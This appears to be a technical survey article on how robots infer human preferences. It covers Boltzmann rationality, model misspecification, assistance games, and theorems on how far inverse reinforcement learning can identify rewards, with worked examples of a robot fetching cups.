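# What Robots Assume About People: Inductive Biases and Priors in Learning Human Models from Interaction Data

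## What a robot assumes about people and why it has to

Robots that work among people need to predict what those people will do next and infer what they want. A delivery robot has to guess which way a pedestrian will step, and an arm that helps a disabled person eat has to guess which food the person wants. In human–robot interaction research, the tool for both is a *human model*, a rule that gives the probability of each human action in a situation, often depending on what the person wants. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call it a forward model when it predicts actions from wants and an inverse model when it infers wants from actions.

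A few hours of a person's behaviour will fit many rules for how that person acts equally well, but the robot has to choose one. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer some explanations over others that fit its data equally well. In her 2019 slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Anca Dragan poses the field's question: what is the right inductive bias for human–robot interaction?

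### Two cups

A person sits at a table with two cups, A and B, out of reach. A robot arm attached to the table has to fetch the cup the person wants. The person doesn't say which one, but reaches towards the cups more than once, and the robot has to infer the choice from the direction of those reaches alone.

The person's *policy* is the rule by which they act, which here determines how often they reach towards A or B. (The robot has a policy too, and the aim is to find a good one.) A *reward function* describes what the person wants by scoring states or actions. Here a reach towards the wanted cup scores 1 and a reach towards the other cup scores 0. The robot's *hypothesis space* is the set of reward functions or human models it can consider, in this case "wants A" and "wants B". Its *prior* is the probabilities it assigns to them before the first reach, which are 0.5 and 0.5 because it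 has no reason to favour either cup.

A reaching movement alone doesn't show what the person is reaching for or why. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely (2007) give the example of a friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup. The friend could be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup, or measuring the water. The psychologists class this as an inverse problem, one where too many solutions fit the evidence, and compare it with vision, where endlessly many arrangements of objects would cast the same image on the retina. Human vision copes by assuming, among other things, that light comes from above, which is true outdoors but can be false under a lamp. The robot at the table likewise needs some assumption that links what a person wants to how they reach, and it will misjudge what the person wants when that assumption is wrong.

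### Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann formula

Given such an assumption, the rest is Bayes' rule:

P(preference | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preference) × P(preference)

The probability of a preference after seeing the behaviour (the posterior) is proportional to the probability of that behaviour in someone with that preference, times the prior. The middle term is the human model. The usual choice for it in robotics is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

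P(action | θ) = exp(β × Q(action; θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a; θ))

Here θ is the preference, Q is the value of an action to a person with that preference, and the sum is over every action a available to them. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action.

At the table, the value gap between the two reaches is 1, so a person who wants A reaches towards A with probability exp(β)/(exp(β) + 1). This probability is 0.73 if β is 1 and 0.993 if β is 5. Suppose the robot sees three reaches towards A and one towards B. Each reach towards A multiplies the odds on A by exp(β), and each reach towards B divides them by the same amount, so the odds after all four reaches are exp(2β). If β is 1, the odds are 7.4 to 1, which gives a posterior of 0.88 for A. If β is 5, they are about 22,000 to 1, which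 gives a posterior of 0.99995.

With the same four reaches and the same prior, one robot might sensibly ask first while another will go straight for the cup. They differ only in β, which an engineer set by hand (Dragan's slides call it a "hacky hyperparameter"). The very confident robot also had reason to doubt its setting, because if β really were 5, a three-to-one split in favour of the wanted cup would occur in only about one in 38 sets of four reaches. In such cases, Dragan advises estimating β along with the preference, and doubting the model when the person looks too clumsy for it.

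The formula comes from mathematical psychology. In 1959 Duncan Luce published a choice axiom. Its main consequence, according to Decision Science News, is that if each option has a positive strength, the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain how this leads to the Boltzmann model that roboticists use. Setting each option's strength to the exponential of its reward gives the Luce–Shepard rule, which becomes the Boltzmann model when the options are whole trajectories, such as every path a hand could take to a cup.

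A second route to it comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper of 2008, built their method on the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the robot knows only how well the person does on average. Many distributions over actions match that average, and the principle picks the one that commits to the least beyond it. That distribution turns out to be the exponential one, with β as the multiplier that enforces the average. At the table, an average score of 0.73 per reach gives β = 1. (With only two possible reaches the average already fixes everything. The principle starts to matter when a hand can take thousands of paths.)

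The formula applies to many kinds of behaviour, which is part of its appeal. If the arm starts moving toward cup A and the person hits the stop button, Dragan's slides treat this as a choice between stopping the arm and letting it carry on, so the denominator has two terms. A shove against the arm is treated the same way.

The Boltzmann model also inherits a problem from Luce's rule, which suits options that are plainly different from one another, as paths through space are not. If a person can take one path on the left or an equally good one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers the left path's probability to 0.25, even though that path is as good as before. Bobu and colleagues tested this with a small online grid puzzle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. With three similar paths on the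 right, 41% of another group still went left. The Boltzmann model's prediction of 23% was far too low, though that second group had only 37 people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that people fail to act optimally in ways that no amount of random noise describes.

### Why start from rationality at all

One argument for having a robot assume that people are nearly rational is that people seem to assume this about each other from very early in life, even though psychologists have documented departures from rational choice since the 1970s. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) recounts an experiment in which infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to approach a large circle, until they were used to it. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. The infants looked longer when the small circle made its familiar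 jump than when it took a new, straight path, which suggests that the unnecessary jump surprised them. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) explain such results by a principle of rational action, according to which one-year-olds expect an action to reach its goal by the most efficient means available.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tests this idea quantitatively, using the same method as the two-cup example. It models the choice of actions with an exponential formula containing a parameter β, then uses Bayes' rule to infer goals from actions. Sixteen people watched dots move through a maze towards objects marked A, B and C, and rated how likely each goal was at various points along the way. Their ratings correlated at 0.82 with a model in which the dot has a single fixed goal, and at 0.97 with one in which the goal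 can change midway. When people instead judged in hindsight what the dot's goal had been, the correlation fell to 0.57 for the fixed-goal model but was 0.95 for the changing-goal model.

A much cruder rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards, scored 0.96 and 0.91, so most of the trials did not need a more complex model. In some mazes, though, the dot went around a wall instead of taking a shorter route to B through a gap. People then rated A almost twice as likely as B, even while the dot's latest steps fitted both goals equally well. Unlike the cruder rule, the models that used the whole path predicted this difference.

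All of this is evidence about observers. The dots had no preferences, so experiments like these cannot show that reading people as near-rational leads to correct conclusions about them. The same limit applies to the later work that *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* surveys, where models of this kind closely match what observers infer about other people's beliefs, costs and habits. A robot designer can draw a more modest conclusion, that people probably expect others to read them as pursuing goals efficiently and may act accordingly around a robot.

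Ho and Griffiths want a human model to be accurate and to generalise. The engineering argument for assuming that people are rational is that the assumption generalises very well. Once the robot knows what a person values, it can work out what that person should do in a situation neither has seen before. But Ho and Griffiths say bluntly that the assumption is false.

### Three degrees of structure

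Designers choose how much a robot should assume about people, and Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) distinguish three options in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*.

A *model-free* robot has no human model. It learns only its own policy, by trial and error. For example, it fetches a cup, observes the result, and adjusts its policy.

A robot with a *black-box model* predicts what the person will do using a rule, usually a neural network, fitted to behaviour without assuming that the person has goals. The simplest version is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the network to predict the recorded action in each recorded situation. The robot then plans around the predictions.

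A robot with a *theory-of-mind model* assumes that goals or a reward function guide the person's actions, and it learns only the specific goals or function. The Boltzmann robot at the table has this kind of model.

A black-box model and a theory-of-mind model can make different predictions after two cups swap places. Suppose cup A was on the left and the person mostly reached left. A black-box model trained only on that arrangement has no basis for predicting anything but more reaches to the left. The theory-of-mind model infers that the person wants A, so it now predicts a reach to the right. If the person did want A, the built-in assumption about goals means the robot does not need to collect more data to predict the change. But if the person reached left because of a stiff shoulder, the black-box model's prediction is correct.

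The amount of data also matters. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 contest to predict how people choose between pairs of gambles. With 90 pairs to learn from, models by psychologists and economists mostly beat off-the-shelf machine learning. By 2021 researchers had collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, and an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory. A model that mixed those theories matched the network with far less data. Robots usually have little data (four reaches towards a cup, for example), which is why Swamy and colleagues paid so much attention to sample size when they compared all three designs in driving simulations. Dragan, who co-wrote that paper, has since criticized both theory-based and black-box models. The abstract that UW ECE (2022) posted for one of her talks describes people as a bag of heuristics and biases, and black-box models as a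 bag of spurious correlations that predict very well in familiar conditions and fail badly outside them.

### When the assumption is wrong

*Misspecification* means that no setting of the robot's model matches the real person. A small change to the table example is enough to produce it. Suppose the person's hand drifts towards A whichever one they want, perhaps because A is on the side of their better arm. They reach towards A 90 times in 100 when they want A, and still do so 60 times in 100 when they want B. Today they want B.

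The Boltzmann robot's model does not include a drift. The robot counts each reach towards A as evidence for A, and because more than half the reaches go towards A, that evidence accumulates. The table compares this robot with one that has the correct human model, for runs in which exactly 60% of the reaches go towards A.

| Reaches towards A and B | Probability of A: Boltzmann robot, β = 1 | Probability of A: robot with the correct model |
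|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 12 and 8 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 30 and 20 | 0.99995 | 0.0000002 |

Here more data makes the robot more confident in the wrong cup, whereas with ordinary noise it would correct the error. Tuning β does not help, because any β above 0 pushes the odds in the same direction and its size changes only the speed. A better prior does not help for long either, since odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of B are cancelled out after about 35 reaches. After the original three reaches towards A and one towards B, the Boltzmann robot gave A a probability of 0.88, but a robot with the correct model would have given it 0.46, close to undecided.

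The drift is an error about *how people choose*, since the true preference, B, was in the hypothesis space all along. A robot can also be wrong about *what people could want*. If the person wants the sugar bowl next to cup A and reaches for it without a slip, no candidate on the robot's list fits. After four reaches towards A, the robot with β at 1 gives cup A a probability of 0.98 and fetches a cup the person doesn't want. Swamy and colleagues illustrate both errors with driving. A driver who fails to see a car in their blind spot breaks the robot's assumptions about how people plan, while a driver who sees the car and dislikes having it there breaks its assumptions about what people care about.

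A robot with too short a list of human goals would mistake a purposeful person for a clumsy one, because it could only explain a detour as noise. In Baker and colleagues' study of a moving dot, the fixed-goal model matched observers best with β at 0.5, which treats the dot as more careless than the β of 2 that worked best for the changing-goal model. More observation may not correct the mistake, since behaviour alone provably cannot determine both what people want and how they go about getting it.

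### Assistance games

So far the robot has only watched. A helper also acts, and the person it helps knows that it is learning. An *assistance game* is a model of helping in which person and robot share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. The game consists of

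- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- transition probabilities, which give the next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and the parameter θ;
- a starting distribution P₀ over states and parameters, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The initial state and θ, which represents what the human wants, are drawn from a distribution P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀, which serves as the robot's prior. At every step, both see the state, act, and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning what the human wants, even without a separate instruction to do so. The robot does not adopt those wants as its own. In the paper's example, a robot that learns that someone craves coffee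 in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as well as they can for themselves, as though no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is in general not the best way for a person to behave, and they show why with an example. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1.

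A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If they consider only the value of what they make themselves, they make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that began with every θ equally likely then learns only that θ is below one half. It estimates θ at 0.25, the average over that range, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this human. If the human had instead made one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, the robot would have inferred that they were indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. The robot learns more from the slightly worse action, so a person who understands the robot will choose it.

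*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a distinctive feature of assistance games, which is that the robot's belief after an action depends on the human's entire policy. What an action means therefore depends on what the person would have done with other preferences, and this is a reason to doubt any simple human model. The robot still has to make assumptions about people, and the framework adds the assumption that both players start from the same prior.

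Other recent work studies larger and longer assistance games. Earlier studies mostly used about ten possible rewards or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses up to roughly 10^400. For simplicity, it assumes that the human's actions depend only on the current state and θ. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated rounds in which the human's preferences can shift. Its algorithms prescribe how both the human and the robot learn, but real people may not learn as prescribed.

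### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof holds for every case that meets its premises, but no proof can show whether the person at the table meets them.

In a simulation, the researcher writes the artificial person's reward function and can check what the robot learns against it, as with the drifting hand. But the artificial person has only the quirks that somebody thought to program. Swamy and colleagues warn that the quirks they simulated may not be representative of those a robot would meet in real life.

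Recordings of human behaviour capture the quirks of real people. Because they show what people did but not what they wanted, they work well for testing a robot's predictions but poorly for testing whether it has correctly inferred someone's preferences. The people recorded were also not reacting to the robot that will later use the model.

Experiments with participants can show whether a robot's help was useful, but the participants' true reward still can't be observed. Bobu and colleagues told participants to take short paths and avoid an obstacle, but could not assume that people cared about nothing else, so they needed a control group to measure how much people preferred left over right. Laboratory tasks also tend to be small and safe.

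Field trials and crash investigations have the real stakes that laboratories lack, but they rarely have a comparison group. Because an investigation begins with a failure, it can show that a wrong assumption about a person contributed to one crash, but not how often the same assumption did no harm.

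## What can be proved about inferring preferences with a wrong human model

The robot at the table settled on the wrong cup because its human model did not allow for a drifting hand. One repair would be to assume nothing about the person in advance and have the robot learn both what they want and how they go wrong from the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both, however much of it the robot sees.

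### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which represents everything that turns those wants into action, including skill, habit and error. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the person's policy is p(R). The robot needs R but observes only p(R). To rule out a shortage of data as the problem, they assume the robot knows the policy completely. It can already predict what the person will do in every situation, so more observation would not help.

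Suppose the person at the table reaches towards A when rested and towards B when tired, and the robot has learned this pattern. Most onlookers would conclude that the person wants A and reaches towards B by mistake when tired. Other explanations predict exactly the same reaches but imply that the robot should act differently.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | Cup to fetch when they are rested | Cup to fetch when they are tired |
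|---|---|---|---|
| A | Well when rested, badly when tired | A | A |
| A when rested, B when tired | Perfectly | A | B |
| Nothing | By reflex | Either | Either |
| B when rested, A when tired | Always the worse option | B | A |
| B | Badly when rested, well when tired | B | B |

Any behaviour can be explained as that of a perfect chooser by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces the behaviour exactly. The reflex explanation pairs a planner that ignores reward with a reward of zero everywhere. The explanation in which the person always chooses the worse option uses the negative of the perfect chooser's reward and a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The explanation in which the person wants B and errs when rested reverses both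 parts of the onlookers' explanation. Its reward is the opposite of the real one and its planner treats every reward as its opposite, so the two reversals cancel.

The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that returns the policy whatever the reward. So without an assumption about the planner, behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

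A robot in this position also has no policy that guarantees low *regret*, the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about corrupted reward signals to show that whatever the robot does, some reward function it has not ruled out gives it at least half of the worst regret possible.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Preferring simplicity makes learning possible despite many similar impossibility results, so it is natural to try it here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them (their Kolmogorov complexity).

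If a pair fits the behaviour, running its planner on its reward produces that behaviour, so a program for the pair is never much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Adding only a few lines, such as "score 1 if the action matches, otherwise 0" and "pick the highest score", turns a program for the behaviour into one of the odd explanations. The perfect chooser, the reflex and the perverse chooser are therefore all nearly as simple as the simplest possible explanation. Reversing both parts of a pair adds even less code, about two minus signs.

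Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The theorem assumes a language in which the few operations above take little code. This condition is mild because the operations amount to a loop, a comparison and a change of sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is far from the simplest on this scale. It would have to include, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, even though Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently and some people change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The behaviour does not contain any of this information, so including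 it makes the explanation longer.

The problem would remain even if the conjecture were false. If the true pair were the simplest of all, its reversal would still be almost as simple, so a simplicity prior would barely distinguish between a person who wants A and one who wants B. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve this, and neither does requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex. That requirement would exclude the three odd explanations but not mixtures of them, and a reversed pair meets it whenever the original does.

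### Assumptions that would settle it

The robot needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that it can't get from the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. In the table example, two are enough to identify which cup the person wants. The first is that the person wants the same cup whether tired or rested. That leaves two possibilities. Either the person wants A and slips when tired, or the person wants B and slips when rested. The second assumption is that people choose better when rested, which means the person wants A. Both assumptions sound like common sense, but the robot can't learn them from recordings of the person's reaches.

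People constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation. One candidate is the expectation of efficient action that psychologists found in one-year-olds. Boltzmann rationality is a very strong assumption of this kind, because it specifies the whole planner except for one number. Researchers have also tried a weaker assumption in simulation, starting a learned planner near Boltzmann rationality and letting it adapt to the data.

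Knowing how a person reaches a decision might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only an unlikely hand of four tens would beat. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out her odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens. Calling fits both motives, even though they are opposites here. An observer who could see the algorithm in Alice's head could tell them apart, since one version uses her cards and the other uses Bob's confidence. But the observer would first have to know which parts of the algorithm represent the cards.

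The same gap matters for safety when a machine can influence the person it is learning from. An advertising system might show someone a manipulative advert, see them buy the product, and conclude that they like it. The person may be rational and now want the product, or the advert may have overridden wants that never changed. Every purchase fits both explanations, but only the second counts against the advert.

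### What stays unknown with the right human model

Even with a correct planner, the robot cannot infer a unique reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, start from the result that only two kinds of change to the reward leave a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour the same.

The simpler change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If half of all reaches spill the coffee, scoring a clean reach 2 and a spill 0 produces the same behaviour as scoring both 1.

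The other is *potential shaping*. It assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that comes one step later. Suppose a person can walk to the sink directly or by way of the counter, and γ is 0.9. If Φ is 10 at the counter and 0 everywhere else, stepping up to the counter adds 9 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 10. Because the subtraction comes one step later, the detour's total reward changes by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the person has no reason to walk differently.

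Neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies in that environment, so a robot that picks the wrong reward function from the set will still make the right decisions there. If the robot assumes that people always act optimally, it can rule out fewer reward functions. For example, if someone always takes cup A from a table with cups A, B and C, the robot can't tell whether they prefer B to C or C to B.

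The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. If actions have different effects, or later rewards are weighted differently, reward functions that used to rank policies identically can rank them differently. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that none of the standard human models guarantees that the inferred reward will be correct after such a change, even if the human model is correct. Changing only the starting state does not cause this problem. The result weakens the main engineering argument for inferring rewards, which is that they carry over to new situations.

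Observing the person in several environments can reduce the ambiguity for one standard model, a result that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit to Cao and colleagues. Adding environments does not help in general with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an unknown planner can be strange in every environment.

### People who are still learning

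The results so far assume that a person's habits don't change. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. A predictor observes the viewer's choices but not how much the viewer enjoyed them. What it can infer about the viewer's preferences depends on how the viewer learns.

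One assumption is that the viewer is a *no-regret learner*, whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. The predictor can learn only the favourite from such a viewer. Someone who picks thrillers every night has no regret whether thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, or all genres are worth the same. Their choices are the same in both cases, so each night any guess about the values will be far off in at least one of them. The predictor can find the favourite simply by guessing each time that the viewer values only their latest choice. Its total shortfall then exceeds the viewer's by at most 1, if rewards run from 0 to 1.

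The other assumption is that the viewer follows the Boltzmann formula with estimates of value that gradually become correct. The frequencies of the viewer's choices then reveal the values. If the viewer chooses A 73% of the time and B 27%, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1, so with β at 1 the gap in value is also about 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the viewer's own total error grows no faster than the square root of time, the predictor's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so its average error goes to zero. The bound gets worse as the viewer's rarest choice gets rarer, and the calculation needs the correct β. Similar guarantees for matching the viewer's choice probabilities, or just for finding their best action, remain conjectures.

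A person who makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often, reveals more about their preferences than a person who makes none. This holds only if the mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, and according to the same paper, a perfectly Boltzmann person would have to know the exact value of every option.

### How far a small modelling error spreads

A designer can at best hope for a nearly correct human model, and needs to know whether that is enough to infer a nearly correct reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two theorems on this question, one discouraging and one encouraging.

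Hong and colleagues consider a reward function that depends on a list of numbers θ. The person has true numbers θ* and follows a policy π*. The robot assumes a different policy π̃, typically the Boltzmann one, and picks the θ̃ that makes the recorded actions most probable. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model by the *KL divergence* between π* and π̃, which is the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability, averaged over what the person actually does. It is zero for a perfect model and large when people often take actions to which the model gives low probability.

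The discouraging theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any error size ε above zero. There is always some human policy that

- stays within ε of the model in every situation and for every θ,
- makes each recorded action the most likely one in its situation, and
- leads to a squared error ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² of more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidates.

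(The last constant is a little generous. If θ̃ falls in the middle of the range, the farthest candidate may be only a quarter of the largest squared distance away. The error is still about as bad as the range allows.)

In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if θ is near 0 and high ones if it is near 1. The robot sees the person choose 1 once and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but the person greatly overrates a narrow range of numbers around 1. This range can be arbitrarily narrow, so the overrating adds very little to the KL divergence.

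The quirk can do this damage only if it affects exactly the recorded actions and not neighbouring ones. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice. That seems fair, because a person's habits don't depend on which moments a robot records.

The encouraging theorem needs both policies to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. Take any situation and any action, and plot the logarithm of the action's probability against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some c above zero. Then

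E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The average on the left is over datasets, and the one on the right is over the situations the person gets into. If the model's error halves, so does the bound.

The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data. The model's fit to the data is highest at θ̃, and because of the curvature, it is at least (c/2)d² lower at any θ a distance d away. At θ*, the model fits worse than the true policy by the KL divergence. No θ makes it fit better than the true policy, so the fit at θ* is below the fit at θ̃ by at most the KL divergence. If d is the distance between θ* and θ̃, (c/2)d² can therefore be no larger than the KL divergence.

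Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them switch to vanilla. But sensible people can violate the condition. Suppose θ is how much caffeine a person wants, and the left cupboard holds decaf and espresso while the right one holds tea. As θ rises, the person is likely to reach left for decaf, then right for tea, then left again for espresso. Hong and colleagues give a similar example on a small grid, where moving up is the best choice for θ up to 4 and from 6 to 10, but not in between.

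The drifting-hand example shows how useful the bound is. Let θ be how much more the person values A than B, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its true value is −1, so the person wants B. At that value, with β = 1, the robot expects 27% of reaches to go towards A. Suppose the drift adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of reaching towards A, and the robot has plenty of data.

| Actual share of reaches towards A | KL divergence | Inferred θ | Squared error | Most the bound allows |
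|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04 | −0.41 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 0.24 | +0.41 | 1.98 | 6.3 |

With the smaller drift, the bound limits the error in θ to about 0.76, which guarantees that the robot fetches the right cup. With the larger drift, the robot fetches the wrong cup. The theorem still holds, but its bound rules out no possible error, because the squared error in this range cannot exceed 4 anyway.

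Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for two biases, wrong beliefs about how the world responds to actions and too much weight on the near future. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the multiplier can be very large. For wrong beliefs, it is 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)², which comes to 75,000 with the five actions, top reward of 3 and γ of 0.98 used in their grid simulations.

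The simulation results were far better than such numbers would suggest. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could walk past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer, less valuable waypoint, and 30% of moves went astray. Some of these people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In each world, the error in the inferred reward rose with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally. The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, where the robot inferred the landing pad's position from pilots who misjudged their thrust or were still learning.

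In a test with human data, Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, trained a network on their pooled play by behaviour cloning, and treated the network as the true human policy. This cloned policy often crashed before moving far enough sideways, apparently because the players had not allowed for gravity. They then gave the robot a series of human models that blended near-perfect play with the cloned policy. The reward error fell without sudden jumps as the cloned policy's share of the blend increased.

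This is good news, but it is limited because every test inferred only a single number. The blends also moved the model straight towards its target, whereas a designer who improves one part of a human model may well get another part wrong. The target was a single network fitted to ten people, and it may not play like any of them.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate set out to find every error in a human model that still leaves the robot's inference sound. They assume unlimited data, so the robot learns a reward function that, under the wrong model, reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. They count the inference as sound if this reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, on a stricter test, ranks all policies in the same order.

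In the 2024 sensitivity paper they replace this yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions, which they call STARC. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they have nothing to do with each other. Let f be the robot's model and g the way the person really acts, both of them functions from rewards to policies. For the Boltzmann model, f tolerates g with an error of at most ε if and only if

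g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward function R,

where t is some transformation that moves no reward function by more than ε. In plain words, the person's departures from the model must look exactly like a small change in what they want. The smaller drift at the table does look like this. A person who wants B and reaches towards A 40% of the time behaves like a Boltzmann person with a weaker preference for B. At 60% they behave like someone who prefers A.

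The same analysis covers two other standard models. One assumes that people always act optimally. The other, *maximum causal entropy*, assumes that they maximise their reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

| What the robot has wrong | Optimal model | Boltzmann model | Maximum causal entropy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How noisy the person is (β or its counterpart) | Not tolerated | Tolerated, full ranking correct | Tolerated, full ranking correct |
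| The pattern of the noise, if the best action is still the most frequent | Not tolerated | Best policies correct, full ranking not guaranteed | No general guarantee |
| The person's discount factor | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | Not tolerated |
| The person's beliefs about what actions do | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | Not tolerated |

With unlimited data, a wrong β is harmless here because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. But after four reaches, β still determines whether the robot asks or goes straight for the cup.

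Inference can't tolerate a wrong discount factor because of potential shaping. In the walk to the sink, the shaping adds a bonus of 9 at the counter and a penalty of 10 for leaving it. Two people with a γ of 0.9, one with this shaping in their reward and one without, behave identically, so the robot has to draw the same conclusion about both. But if the robot assumes a γ of 0.89, the bonus and the penalty no longer cancel, and the detour gains 9 − 8.9 = 0.1. With a shaping a thousand times larger, it gains 100, which can outweigh everything else in the reward. Evaluated with the robot's γ, the two people's rewards then represent very different preferences, and a single conclusion can't be close to both.

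Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that if the robot's discount factor is wrong, however slightly, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible. In 2023 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking. The same limit applies when the robot is wrong about what actions do. As an example, they describe a person on a grid where every step to the right lands straight ahead or on one of the two diagonals, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these outcomes, and another might give −1 for landing straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal. A step to the right averages 1 under both, so if steps to the left score the exact opposite, the person behaves the same under both. But if the robot thinks that steps always go straight, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

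Skalse and Abate also prove in that paper that, in any model where behaviour varies smoothly with reward, small errors of any kind can reverse the inferred ranking. Suppose one person scores A at 10.01 and B at 10, and another scores them the other way round. With β at 1, the first reaches towards A 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one person's ranking for the other's.

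### Why one group is hopeful and the other is not

Both sets of theorems can be true at once, because they measure different things under different assumptions.

The two people who barely care which cup they get show how the two measures differ. Their reward functions are almost identical by Hong and colleagues' measure, with a squared distance of 0.0002, but as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate object that squared distance can be tiny between rewards with opposite rankings, and huge between a reward and a multiple of itself that ranks everything the same way. That is correct, but it does not settle which measure suits a robot. If a person chooses almost at random because they hardly care, fetching the wrong cup does them almost no harm. But people also choose almost at random between things that matter a great deal to them, such as two insurance policies they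 can't make sense of. In that case their choices reveal little about what they prefer, and a slight bias can reverse the robot's conclusion.

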